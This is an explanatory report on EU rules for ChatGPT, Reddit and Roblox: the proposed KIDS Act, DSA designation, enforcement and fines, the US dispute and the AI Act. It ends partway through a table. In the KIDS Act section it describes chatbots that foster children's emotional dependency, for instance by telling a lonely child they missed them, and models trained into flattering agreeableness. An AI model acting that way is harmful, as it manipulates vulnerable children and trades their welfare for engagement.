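EU institutions have discussed age limits for chatbots mainly as part of the debate about social media. In October 2025, the European Parliament's consumer protection committee voted 32 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions unless parents consent (European Parliament, *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*). The full Parliament backed a minimum age of 16 in November (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). Its resolution has no legal force, because only the Commission can propose EU laws of this kind.

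Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then asked two experts, Fegert and Melchior, to chair a panel on child safety online. Their July 2026 report took a different view of age, recommending that children under 13 not have unsupervised access to social media or AI companions. It also recommended that companies be required to show that their services are safe for minors, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026).

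The Commission presented the KIDS Act on 17 September. The proposals differ most in how they treat AI:

| Proposal | Social media | AI companions and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament (2025, not binding) | Minimum age of 16 without parental consent | The same limit for AI companions |
| The panel's report (July 2026) | No unsupervised access under 13 | The same limit for AI companions |
| The Commission's KIDS Act (September 2026) | No accounts under 13, supervised accounts at 13 and 14, own accounts from 15 | No minimum age; parental tools control access under 13, and design rules protect all minors |

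Galissaire explains that Article 14 of the Commission's published plan lets younger children use chatbots if their parents enable and control the access. The day before the Commission published the plan, ABC News' *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13* (2026) had said that the ban for under-13s would include chatbots.

Galissaire asks why a 12-year-old could use an AI companion with a parent's permission but could not have a social media account, and wants the Commission to justify the difference with evidence. The difference is fairly easy to justify for a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, because children use it mainly to look things up and do schoolwork, and a ban would stop that too. This argument is much weaker for an app whose only purpose is to act as a friend. The parental supervision that the Commission relies on may also be weak, since many French parents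 underestimated their children's use.

National laws could make age limits differ across the EU. In July 2026, France became the first EU country to ban social media for under-15s, and von der Leyen did not rule out higher national age limits, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*. Two months later, the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presented a single age of 15 for independent accounts as a way to replace diverging national rules.

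### What the KIDS Act would require of chatbots

The KIDS Act would apply to "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use as well as to AI companions, so it could cover ChatGPT whether or not it counts as a search engine or platform. Article 14 sets the same duties for both, according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks before releasing a chatbot and, unless they are small, monitor it afterwards.

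The central rule forbids designs that simulate a personal relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Virkkunen said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. But the proposal does not ban comfort or friendliness, and Roeingh doubts that companies can predict where attachment becomes dependency. A chatbot might tell a lonely child that it missed them, promise always to be there and invite them to come back when they feel misunderstood. Each message could pass a safety check, and the harm might appear only after months.

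A regulator could probably deal with the clearest cases, such as a chatbot that acts hurt when a child says goodbye or claims that nobody else understands the child. Cases that arise from how companies train their models are harder. People tend to reward agreeable, sympathetic answers during training, which can make a model feel like a friend even if nobody designed it as one. Roeingh points out that Article 14 does not expressly mention training.

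The other main restriction is on memory. By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where this is necessary for safety. That would go further than the DSA, which lets OpenAI leave memory on by default. Roeingh sees a paradox, because memory can strengthen an unhealthy attachment but can also protect a child. For example, if a girl tells ChatGPT that she is thinking about suicide, it should still be able to use that information when she talks to it the next day.

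The safety exception would allow this, but OpenAI would have to decide what to remember and for how long. It could keep a short warning about the risk without storing the rest of the conversation. Even a warning is sensitive information about a child's health, so the exception would protect children best if the final law limited how long companies could keep the data and what else they could use it for.

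The proposal would forbid companies to automatically activate assistants built into social networks, video services and games, or to encourage minors to use them. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the plan as switching off AI companions for minors by default. Roeingh describes this part as covering embedded assistants, so the ChatGPT app would not necessarily be switched off for teenagers.

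Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, called the proposal "a necessary step" in October. The Commission has been gathering feedback on the text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve before it can become law. Parliament has asked for a stricter age limit on AI companions than the Commission proposed, so the rules for chatbots could still change considerably.

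## Reddit and Roblox, designated on the same day

Reddit and Roblox crossed the same user threshold as ChatGPT, but they were much easier to classify. Reddit is a discussion site where people post text, links and pictures in communities devoted to a topic. On Roblox, people play games that other users made. Users of both services publish material that anyone can find, so both are online platforms under the DSA. According to the European Commission's list, Reddit declared an average of 57.2 million monthly users in the EU and Roblox 46.6 million.

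### Roblox's narrow margin

Roblox is 1.6 million users above the threshold, so a fall of about 3.5% would take it below. PPC Land calls this the thinnest margin of any designated service except the pornography site XNXX, which has exactly 45 million users. LinkedIn is also closer to the threshold than Roblox if only its logged-in users are counted.

A fall of that size is quite possible. Roblox reported 48 million EU users for the six months to 13 February 2026, and the lower figure on the Commission's list is probably its next half-yearly count. Daily users worldwide fell from 152 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 123 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Interspace Music's *Roblox Daily Active Users Fall to 123 Million in Q2 2026*. Chief executive David Baszucki attributed this mainly to the time of year, and the latest figure was still 10% higher than a year earlier.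 But The Verge's *Roblox's daily users continue to drop as age-checks slow growth* (2026) attributes part of the decline to new age checks. These checks, which are meant to protect children, could therefore help move Roblox out of the tier with the strictest child-protection duties.

If Roblox's average first fell below 45 million in early 2027, it would keep the extra duties until about the middle of 2028, because the average must stay below the threshold for a year and the duties last another four months after that. By then, Roblox would have had to complete two risk assessments and an audit. Losing the designation would not necessarily end an investigation. The Commission issued preliminary findings against Stripchat in March 2026, ten months after ending the platform's designation.

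The counting method also matters more for Roblox than for ChatGPT. Roblox describes its user figure as an estimate and warns that its methods may change. A method that produced a figure 4% lower would put Roblox below the threshold, so the Commission has good reason to ask how the company counts its users.

### What the platform label adds

Reddit and Roblox have several duties as platforms that ChatGPT does not have as a search engine. Most of these duties already applied to them before they were designated.

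One is to let users challenge moderation decisions, first with the company and then before an independent body. Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) reports 3.1 million appeals from EU users in a year. Roblox fully reversed 25% of the content removals and 11% of the account suspensions and closures that users appealed. Outside bodies sent Roblox only 247 complaints and took a median of 43 days to reach a decision.

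Reddit and Roblox must also comply with Article 28, which requires platforms to keep minors safe and bans ads based on profiling them. PPC Land reports that Roblox limits its video and billboard ads to users aged 13 and over, and chooses ads for younger children by context instead of behaviour. The ban allows contextual ads, but it also covers 13- to 17-year-olds, so Roblox cannot use profiling to choose their billboard ads.

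### Why a game service counts as a platform

Kleffmann (2026) notes in *European Commission Designates Roblox as Very Large Online Platform (DSA)* that Roblox is the first game in the DSA's top tier. Olaizola Rosenblat writes that much of the games industry assumed the law did not apply to it, because games companies sell entertainment and do not see themselves as publishers of what their users say or make.

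The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' Working Group on Gaming and Regulation, of which she is a member, disagreed in a December 2024 submission to the Commission. It argued that game services host information, that some are online platforms, and that a few, such as Roblox, would eventually be very large ones. The group pointed to user-made games, matchmaking (which puts players together for a game), and voice and text chat. In its view, what people can do on a service matters more than whether the company calls it a game. The center's *Working Group on Gaming and Regulation* page lists members from Epic Games and Microsoft as well as regulators and academics, so this is not only the view of the industry's critics.

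The strongest argument for treating Roblox as a platform is that users make games on it. Someone who publishes a game there asks the company to store it and offer it to everyone, much like someone who uploads a video to YouTube. Matchmaking and chat are weaker grounds because private messages, such as those on WhatsApp, do not count. A football game where players compete in matches designed by the developer and talk to each other as they play would probably not be a platform.

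The DSA's exception for minor features could also cover a game that only lets players share a few levels, but not Roblox, which would offer little to play without its users' creations.

Some games companies had already accepted that the DSA applies to them. For example, Epic Games' *Digital Services Act (DSA) Transparency Report* includes an estimate of the company's monthly EU users. Roblox did not publicly resist either. WN Hub's *Roblox's disclosed user figures will subject it to further European Union regulations* (2026) reports that, shortly before the designation, a Roblox spokesperson said the company's user figures showed growth in the EU and that it wanted to work constructively with the Commission.

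### Roblox's child safety record

Roblox was already under investigation when the Commission designated it. The Dutch Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) opened a case on 30 January 2026 into whether Roblox complies with Article 28 (Golunova, 2026, *The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets launches an investigation into Roblox*). The ACM cites reports that children see violent or explicit content, that adults with bad intentions try to contact them, and that misleading design encourages users to buy things. It questioned Roblox before opening the case and has not announced any breach.

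The ACM expected its investigation to take about 12 months, so it could finish soon after the top-tier duties begin. Under Article 56, the ACM can continue the investigation after the designation unless the Commission opens proceedings over the same suspected infringement.

Roblox also faces scrutiny in other countries. TechSpot reports that Texas and Louisiana have sued the company, alleging that weak safeguards let predators target children. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* adds that a US Senate subcommittee is investigating child safety on Roblox, and that Australia's online safety regulator has demanded information about grooming, bullying and hate. These cases don't prove that Roblox broke the law, but they would make it hard for the company to claim in its risk assessment that the dangers were unforeseeable.

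Roblox has responded with selfie-based age checks and chat separated by age. In a reply to the British regulator Ofcom, it said the checks restrict adults from contacting children they do not know. In 2025, Roblox also made games without an age rating unplayable and raised the minimum age for its most restricted games from 17 to 18.

Golunova questions whether Roblox's safeguards are effective. In comments on the Commission's draft guidelines for minors, the Working Group on Gaming and Regulation (2025) wrote that there was no proven, foolproof way to check ages in games. It suggested that building safety and privacy into games for everyone might protect children best. This works well for measures such as chat filters, since a child whom the system mistakes for an adult would still benefit. It does less to stop adults who seek out children, because Roblox cannot keep adults and children apart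 without knowing which users are adults.

Roblox's head of public policy, Nicky Jackson Colaco, told journalists in April 2026 that the company's restrictions were driving children to less regulated services, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The claim is plausible, though convenient for a company under pressure to do more. It is a better reason to regulate those other services than to relax the rules on Roblox.

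Roblox's published figures are a poor measure of how safe children are. In 2025, people in the EU sent Roblox 77,011 reports of illegal content under the heading "protection of minors". Roblox took 2.6 million moderation measures on its own initiative that year, but put only 3,417 of them under that heading and 1.2 million under "other" violations of its terms. Inappropriate messages to a child could fit several headings, so these figures don't show how many children receive them.

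### Live voice, text and play

Researchers can look up old posts on Reddit, but much of what happens on Roblox leaves no lasting record. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that someone studying grooming, harassment or radicalisation there would need live voice and text chat and data on players' behaviour during games. Games companies don't keep many of these interactions for long.

Roblox analyses voice chat as it happens. Software turns speech into text, and an AI model checks the text for violations, so Roblox can suspend someone during the conversation. Only users over 13 who have passed an age check can use voice chat. Roblox names six languages that the model covers, including English, German and French. Dutch and Polish are not among them, although the list may be incomplete. Roblox does not say in its report how long it keeps the transcripts.

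An auditor could test this system without stored conversations. For instance, two testers could play an adult and a child who become friends over several evenings, until the adult suggests moving to another app. The auditor could then see whether and when Roblox intervened. This would show how well the system detects grooming, but not how often real children experience it.

Researchers who wanted to measure that would need records of real conversations. If Roblox had deleted them, it could answer an Article 40 request by saying the data does not exist. Transcripts would also miss some harassment, such as a group of players silently following someone and blocking their way. Roblox's reporting tool lets users capture a whole scene, including its characters and objects. That preserves some evidence, but only of incidents that someone reported.

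If Roblox kept everything, the archive of millions of children's conversations would be a serious privacy risk. The Working Group on Gaming and Regulation's *Feedback to the European Commission on Its Draft Delegated Regulation* proposes encrypted data sharing, anonymisation, and cooperation between researchers and companies on technical problems and costs. Recordings are difficult to anonymise because a voice can identify a person even after their name is removed.

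The same submission points out that the results of product tests could reveal risks from particular features. These results may be the most practical data to share. If Roblox tried a new chat setting on some users first, researchers could compare how many harassment reports each group made without listening to users' conversations.

### Reddit's volunteer moderators

Reddit leaves much of its moderation to volunteers, usually ordinary users, who set each community's rules, remove posts and ban people who misbehave. Reddit's employees enforce separate sitewide rules. Slaughter and May expects Reddit to face challenges with moderation and misinformation as regulators look more closely at how well its measures work.

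The DSA's moderation rules do not clearly cover volunteer moderators. Article 20 gives users a right to complain about decisions "taken by the provider". If a volunteer bans someone from a gardening community, Reddit could argue that the decision was not the company's. The banned person could reply that Reddit gives volunteers the power to ban people and depends on them to use it. The wording favours Reddit, at least where a moderator is enforcing a community's own rules.

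Reddit cannot easily leave its volunteer moderators out of its risk assessment, because Article 34 requires it to consider its content moderation systems. It should therefore examine what happens if the moderators of a large health community stop working or promote false claims about vaccines. As a very large platform, Reddit will also have to publish figures on its moderators for each language. These may be less informative, because they cover the people the company itself devotes to moderation, which probably excludes volunteers.

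On 24 June 2026, two months before the designation, Reddit began restricting chat, the visibility of followers and personalised advertising for EU accounts it identifies as belonging to 13- to 15-year-olds, PPC Land reports. Reddit said it was complying with EU law. But 16- and 17-year-olds are also minors, so these limits alone do not satisfy Article 28.

In February 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Reddit £14.47 million over its handling of children's personal data, including weak age checks. Reddit is appealing the decision. The regulator issued the fine under UK data protection law, so it does not show that Reddit broke the DSA, but the protection of children's data is an obvious subject for the Commission to look for in Reddit's first risk assessment.

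### Who supervises Reddit

The Commission gave conflicting information about which national authority would help it supervise Reddit. Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), published on the day of the designation, names the Irish regulator for both ChatGPT and Reddit, and the Dutch one only for Roblox. PPC Land noticed that the Commission's press release named the same regulators, but its list of designated services gave Reddit's main establishment as Reddit Netherlands B.V. and its coordinator as the Netherlands.

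A later, corrected copy of the European Commission's press release confirms the list, naming the ACM for both Reddit and Roblox. PocketGamer.biz's *Reddit, ChatGPT and Roblox must meet new EU DSA obligations* repeats the corrected version.

The early version may have had the deadline wrong as well as the supervisor. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) gives the end of November as the deadline for the extra duties, as Euronews did. Two news organisations are unlikely to have miscounted four months in the same way, so the mistake may have come from the Commission.

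Roblox has no main establishment in the EU, so its coordinator depends on where its legal representative is. The company appointed DP-Dock Netherlands B.V., in Amsterdam. Under Article 13, authorities can hold a legal representative liable if the company it represents breaks the DSA.

The correction means that the ACM decides on researchers' requests for non-public data from Reddit as well as Roblox. By 6 November, the Commission had not published either designation decision or listed any enforcement step against Reddit or Roblox since designating them.

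## Supervision, fines and the dispute with the United States

The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. Any fine over the new duties is probably years away, because the Commission has issued each of its fines so far about two years or more after designating the company. OpenAI has said it is preparing to comply, but its designation comes during a dispute in which the US government accuses the EU of censorship and of singling out American companies.

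### What Brussels and Dublin each do

Under Article 56, only the Commission can enforce the top-tier duties, such as the risk assessment and the audit. The Commission and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, share responsibility for enforcing OpenAI's other duties. If ChatGPT's contact point for users stopped working, for example, Coimisiún na Meán could act unless the Commission had already opened proceedings over the same problem.

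Coimisiún na Meán can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines of up to 6% of turnover. According to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*, Irish law also lets the regulator issue compliance notices and agree commitments with companies. A ChatGPT user in Portugal can complain to the Portuguese coordinator, which can pass the complaint to Coimisiún na Meán. Any national coordinator that suspects a breach of the duties specific to very large platforms and search engines can ask the Commission to look into it.

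### How a case would proceed

If the Commission suspected in 2027 that OpenAI's first risk assessment ignored what happens in very long conversations, it would probably start with a request for information, which does not require a formal case. Article 67 allows either a simple request or a binding decision. OpenAI could ignore a simple request without risking a fine, but a misleading answer could bring a fine of up to 1% of turnover. The Commission can also send requests to others, including OpenAI's auditor. It sent the largest services more than 80 requests in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

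The Commission can also interview people with their consent, inspect OpenAI's offices, and order the company to explain its algorithms and give access to its databases. In this example, the most useful evidence might be an internal email showing that a manager rejected a proposal to test long conversations.

If the suspicion remained, the Commission would open formal proceedings, which would not mean it had found a breach. When users are at urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it finishes investigating.

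The Commission would then send OpenAI its preliminary findings, including what it thinks OpenAI should do about the suspected breach. OpenAI would have at least 14 days to reply and could see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material and internal documents. The European Board for Digital Services would also give its views. The Commission cannot base its final decision on an objection that OpenAI has had no chance to answer.

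OpenAI could try to end the case by offering commitments, such as testing every new model in conversations lasting several hours. If the Commission accepted them, it would make them binding and drop the case, but it could reopen the case if OpenAI broke them. The Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress in June 2025 but still fined the company 13 months later.

Without commitments from OpenAI, the Commission either closes the investigation or adopts a non-compliance decision. It can add a fine only if OpenAI acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it had happened before. For a breach of the top-tier duties, OpenAI would also have to write an action plan and pay for an audit of how it carried the plan out. The Board has a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether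 it is good enough.

If OpenAI still failed to comply, the Commission could impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. OpenAI could challenge any of these penalties in the EU courts, but Article 81 lets the judges increase a fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

The DSA allows a temporary block on a service, but the conditions make a block very unlikely for ChatGPT. The Commission would first have to exhaust its other powers, and an Irish court would have to order the block at the request of Coimisiún na Meán. The breach would have to be causing serious harm and involve a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A block lasts four weeks unless the court extends it.

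### The fines so far

By the end of August 2026, the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA:

| Service | Date | Fine | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading "verified" check marks, a deficient advertising archive, too little data for researchers |
| Temu | 28 May 2026 | €200 million | Failure to assess the risk of illegal products properly |
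| AliExpress | 20 July 2026 | €550 million | Failure to do enough against the sale of illegal products |

The fine on X was the first under the law and followed two years of investigation, as MLex's *As EU DSA enforcement ramps up, 2026 will be a crucial year* notes. It was still the only fine at the end of 2025, by which time the Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings, so most cases had not reached a decision.

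Temu's case was the quickest of the three, taking just under two years from designation to fine. According to PPC Land, the Commission designated the shopping platform on 31 May 2024, opened proceedings on 31 October, issued preliminary findings on 28 July 2025 and imposed the fine on 28 May 2026. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case.

If the Commission moved at the same pace as it did against Temu, it would open proceedings against OpenAI at the end of January 2027, issue preliminary findings in late October 2027 and impose a fine in late August 2028. The public might then learn that the Commission objected to OpenAI's first risk assessment several months before being able to read the assessment in March 2028. A ChatGPT case would probably take longer, because it is much harder to establish that a chatbot's design made people dependent on it than to buy a toy on Temu and test whether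 it is safe.

### What 6% would mean for OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports. Based on that figure, the maximum fine would be about $780 million, and the maximum periodic penalty about $1.8 million a day. A misleading answer to a request for information could bring a fine of up to $130 million.

The actual ceiling would probably be higher, because the law uses turnover in the financial year before the decision, which would be 2027 for a fine in August 2028. Every additional $10 billion of revenue raises the ceiling by $600 million. The turnover is worldwide, so revenue from US subscribers would count too.

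The ceiling is a poor guide to the likely fine, however. Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings, had revenue of roughly €50 billion in 2024, which makes its €200 million fine about 0.4% of turnover. The same percentage of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be around $50 million. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how ChatGPT works could easily matter more than the accompanying fine.

### The supervisory fee

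Very large services also pay an annual fee for their own supervision, whether or not they have done anything wrong. The Commission charged them €58.2 million in 2024, according to Euronews (2025), and €54.8 million in 2025. Each year's fees cover the next year's costs. In 2025 the Commission spent €15.7 million less than it had collected, partly because it hired staff later than planned, and it will take the surplus into account in a later estimate. Supervision took the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff that year, fewer than six for each of the 24 services designated at the end of the year.

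The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how to divide the cost of supervision among services. Each service's share depends on its number of users and how much of the year it was subject to the top-tier duties. Services with 45 to 54.9 million users have a weight of 1, and each further 10 million users adds 0.2. If that scale continues, ChatGPT's latest figure of 185.6 million users gives it a weight of 3.8, so its basic share for a full year would be nearly four times that of Roblox.

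OpenAI may not have to pay this fee, because a company's total fee cannot exceed 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit in the preceding financial year. (*Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*, a Reuters report in InnovationAus, wrongly gives this cap as the fee itself.) A company that makes a loss pays nothing, and the remaining companies cover its share. OpenAI was making heavy losses in 2025. If that continues, companies such as Google and Meta will in effect pay for the supervision of ChatGPT. Even with a profit of $1 billion, OpenAI would pay at most $500,000. By comparison, Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

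Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023 and won on procedural grounds on 10 September 2025. The Commission had calculated user numbers with data from outside companies and attached its method to each fee decision. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and a parallel judgment on Meta, the General Court of the European Union annulled the decisions. It held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block.

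The companies did not get their money back. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in a press release that the annulled decisions would remain in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method correctly. That period had not started by the end of March 2026, because both judgments were under appeal. Nine other challenges to fees were pending, from Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat as well as Meta and TikTok.

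The judgments did not settle whether outside data is a fair way to count users, as Tar and Newman (2025) pointed out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*. But the Court accepted that the Commission may use a common method for all companies, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Brandstätter (2026) adds in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that the uncertainty also affects smaller and hybrid services, for which the method could determine whether they reach the threshold.

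If a common method of counting users relied on data from outside companies, it might count all of ChatGPT's users. Those companies can estimate how many people visit the website or open the app, but they would struggle to tell which of them received an answer based on a web search. Counting everyone would raise OpenAI's basic share of the fee, but would not change what the company paid while it was making a loss.

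### OpenAI's response

OpenAI has not publicly attacked the designation. Reddit and Roblox were similarly cooperative. Designation brings stricter regulation, but the Irish Times quoted Roblox as "proud to be the first gaming platform to reach this milestone in the EU".

OpenAI could prepare to comply and still ask the General Court to annul the decision. It had two months from notification to do so, plus the ten days that EU courts add to such time limits. If the Commission notified OpenAI on 31 August, the deadline was 10 November. No challenge had become public by early December, but one could still emerge because the EU's Official Journal publishes notices of new cases with a delay. For example, Zalando lodged its appeal in November 2025, and the notice appeared the following year.

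If OpenAI did let the deadline pass, it has probably lost the chance to argue in court that ChatGPT is not a search engine at all. EU courts do not normally let a company raise that argument years later when challenging a fine. OpenAI could still dispute how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, since that depends on how the Commission interprets its own decision. This argument may be more valuable to a company that would accept regulation of its search feature but not of private conversations.

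### The American objections

The US government objected to the DSA long before the Commission designated ChatGPT. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign rules and fines aimed at American technology companies. He also ordered a review of whether European policies encouraged censorship. In August, days after the EU and the United States published the terms of a trade deal, he threatened further tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

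The dispute escalated after the fine on X. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. The US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named SAP, Spotify and Mistral among possible targets. On 23 December 2025, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA. Another was Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that had tested ChatGPT earlier that year by posing as 13-year-olds.

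The Commission condemned the visa bans and said the EU had the right to regulate its own market. It has also insisted that its digital laws were not part of the trade deal. On the day of ChatGPT's designation, The Irish Times reported that Washington still accused the EU of treating American companies unfairly and infringing free speech, and that the Commission replied that its laws apply to companies wherever they are based.

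The fines support the Commission's reply. Temu and AliExpress, which both belong to groups founded in China, account for €750 million of the €870 million. The American complaint is stronger about the burden of the rules than about the fines. Of the 28 designated services, 20 belong to American companies or organisations, so Americans do most of the risk assessments and pay for most of the audits. But the threshold is the same for everyone, and the imbalance exists mainly because Europeans use so many American services. A uniform threshold can still be discriminatory if lawmakers chose it for its uneven effects, but this one also covers Zalando, which is German, and XVideos, a pornography site run by a Czech company.

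The censorship charge is harder to assess. The Commission did not fine X for refusing to delete posts, and the DSA leaves the definition of illegal speech to other laws. However, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued in a July 2025 report that the law pressures companies to restrict lawful political speech, and that companies will apply the same restrictions worldwide because separate rules for Europe are impractical. Companies do have to assess risks to "civic discourse", a vague term, and a nervous company might remove more than it needs to.

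This concern could apply more to ChatGPT than to a social network. A social network can hide a post in Germany and leave it up in Ohio, but OpenAI might prefer to train one model for everyone. If it made that model more cautious about immigration to satisfy the Commission, Americans would get the more cautious answers too. OpenAI could avoid this by giving the model different instructions in Europe. It would also have a good legal reason to resist making the model more cautious, because Article 35 requires it to consider freedom of expression when it chooses measures to reduce risks.

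### Whether a political body should enforce the law

Some critics accept the DSA but object to the Commission as its enforcer. The DSA requires national coordinators to act with "complete independence" and to take no instructions from any other public authority, but it has no equivalent rule for the Commission. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but the Commission is a political body. It proposes laws, negotiates trade deals with the United States and decides whether to fine American companies.

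These critics' best example is a letter Breton published in August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. It reminded Musk of X's duties under the DSA. The Commission later said Breton had not agreed the timing or wording with its president, Ursula von der Leyen. The letter had no legal effect, but it made DSA enforcement look like a way to warn a platform about a political interview.

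Political control could also make enforcement too weak. The Commission might delay a case against OpenAI, or impose a smaller fine, to protect a trade deal. The Commission fined X less than four months after Trump's August threat, so threats have not stopped enforcement altogether. It is much harder to know whether they have delayed other cases or reduced the fines, because the Commission does not have to explain why it has not acted.

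The procedure limits how far politics can influence a decision against a company. The Commission has to disclose its objections, hear the company's reply and defend any fine before judges who can change the amount. These safeguards do much less to limit political influence over whether the Commission opens a case at all. Outsiders can complain and the Board can give advice, but neither can force the Commission to start proceedings.

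The obvious alternative under the existing system is to leave the largest companies to their home regulators. For OpenAI, Google, Meta and many others, that would mean Ireland, a small country whose economy depends heavily on American technology companies. Lawmakers centralised enforcement partly to avoid that bottleneck. An independent EU agency would avoid both problems but would require new legislation. The Commission must evaluate the DSA by November 2027, including how well it is enforced, which will involve assessing its own work.

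## How the AI Act and other EU laws apply to ChatGPT alongside the DSA

The EU's AI Act also applies to ChatGPT. It regulates the model that generates the answers and the software around it, while the DSA regulates the service that OpenAI offers to the public. Both laws require OpenAI to assess "systemic risks", but the term has a different meaning in each, and some harms fit neither meaning.

### The model, the system and the service

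OpenAI trains a language model, which the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model because it can perform many tasks. The company then adds a chat window, memory, a search tool and safety filters, which turn the model into an "AI system". Article 3 defines this term broadly as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or recommendations (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The DSA becomes relevant when OpenAI offers the system to people in the EU as a search engine.

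The model behind ChatGPT can also run in OpenAI's coding tool and, through the API, in other companies' products. The AI Act's rules on models cover all these uses, but the DSA designation names only ChatGPT.

Selling a chatbot rather than a model would not exempt OpenAI from the AI Act's model rules. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company generally places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own product and sells it. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk.

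Before the designation, no EU law required OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of the finished chatbot. Marco Bassini argues in Il Sole 24 Ore that the DSA now does. Assessing the finished chatbot matters because two chatbots built on the same model can carry quite different risks if, for example, only one remembers past conversations.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model.

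The DSA lists systemic risks without defining the term. CMPF, a research centre on media freedom at the European University Institute, notes that people generally take it to mean risks with a pervasive impact on society.

A model that could guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon would pose a systemic risk under the AI Act. The danger comes from what the model can do, and other companies' products built on it could pose the same danger. If ChatGPT nearly always cited the same few national newspapers and local ones lost their readers, that would be a systemic risk under the DSA. A much weaker model could do the same harm to local newspapers if enough people used it.

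The two laws also use different tests for which companies have to assess these risks. The DSA's test is based on the number of users, while the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a company can still try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice the threshold, so the company's current leading models are almost certainly above it.

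The categories of systemic risk in the AI Act and the DSA overlap. Both laws mention public health, public security and fundamental rights, and a model that could run a convincing disinformation campaign by itself might pose a systemic risk under both.

### What the AI Act requires of OpenAI

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the duties that apply to most general-purpose models. OpenAI must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, it must also do the following:

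- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity

The Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 that sets out how companies can meet these duties, and OpenAI has signed it. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks for these models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories describe the results in a "model report" for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act.

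Signing the code does not create a legal presumption that OpenAI complies with the law, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. But a company can show how it complies by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company that follows neither a code nor a European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

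Article 50 of the AI Act sets transparency rules for AI systems, regardless of how many users they have. OpenAI must ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, as it probably is to most people who open ChatGPT. It must also mark the text, images, audio and video that ChatGPT generates so that software can recognise them as artificial. This is harder for text than for images, because rewriting a few sentences may remove the mark.

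Some duties in Article 50 apply to users of ChatGPT. The AI Act requires a company that makes a deepfake with ChatGPT to disclose that the content is artificial, but exempts someone who makes one for purely personal use. The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. There is also a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, according to the law firm Cobalt.

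The July amendments also banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For a general tool such as ChatGPT, the ban applies only if the company lacks adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without major technical changes. The DSA requires OpenAI to assess the spread of illegal images, but the AI Act can make it unlawful to offer the tool.

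The amendments left the AI Act with a staggered timetable:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
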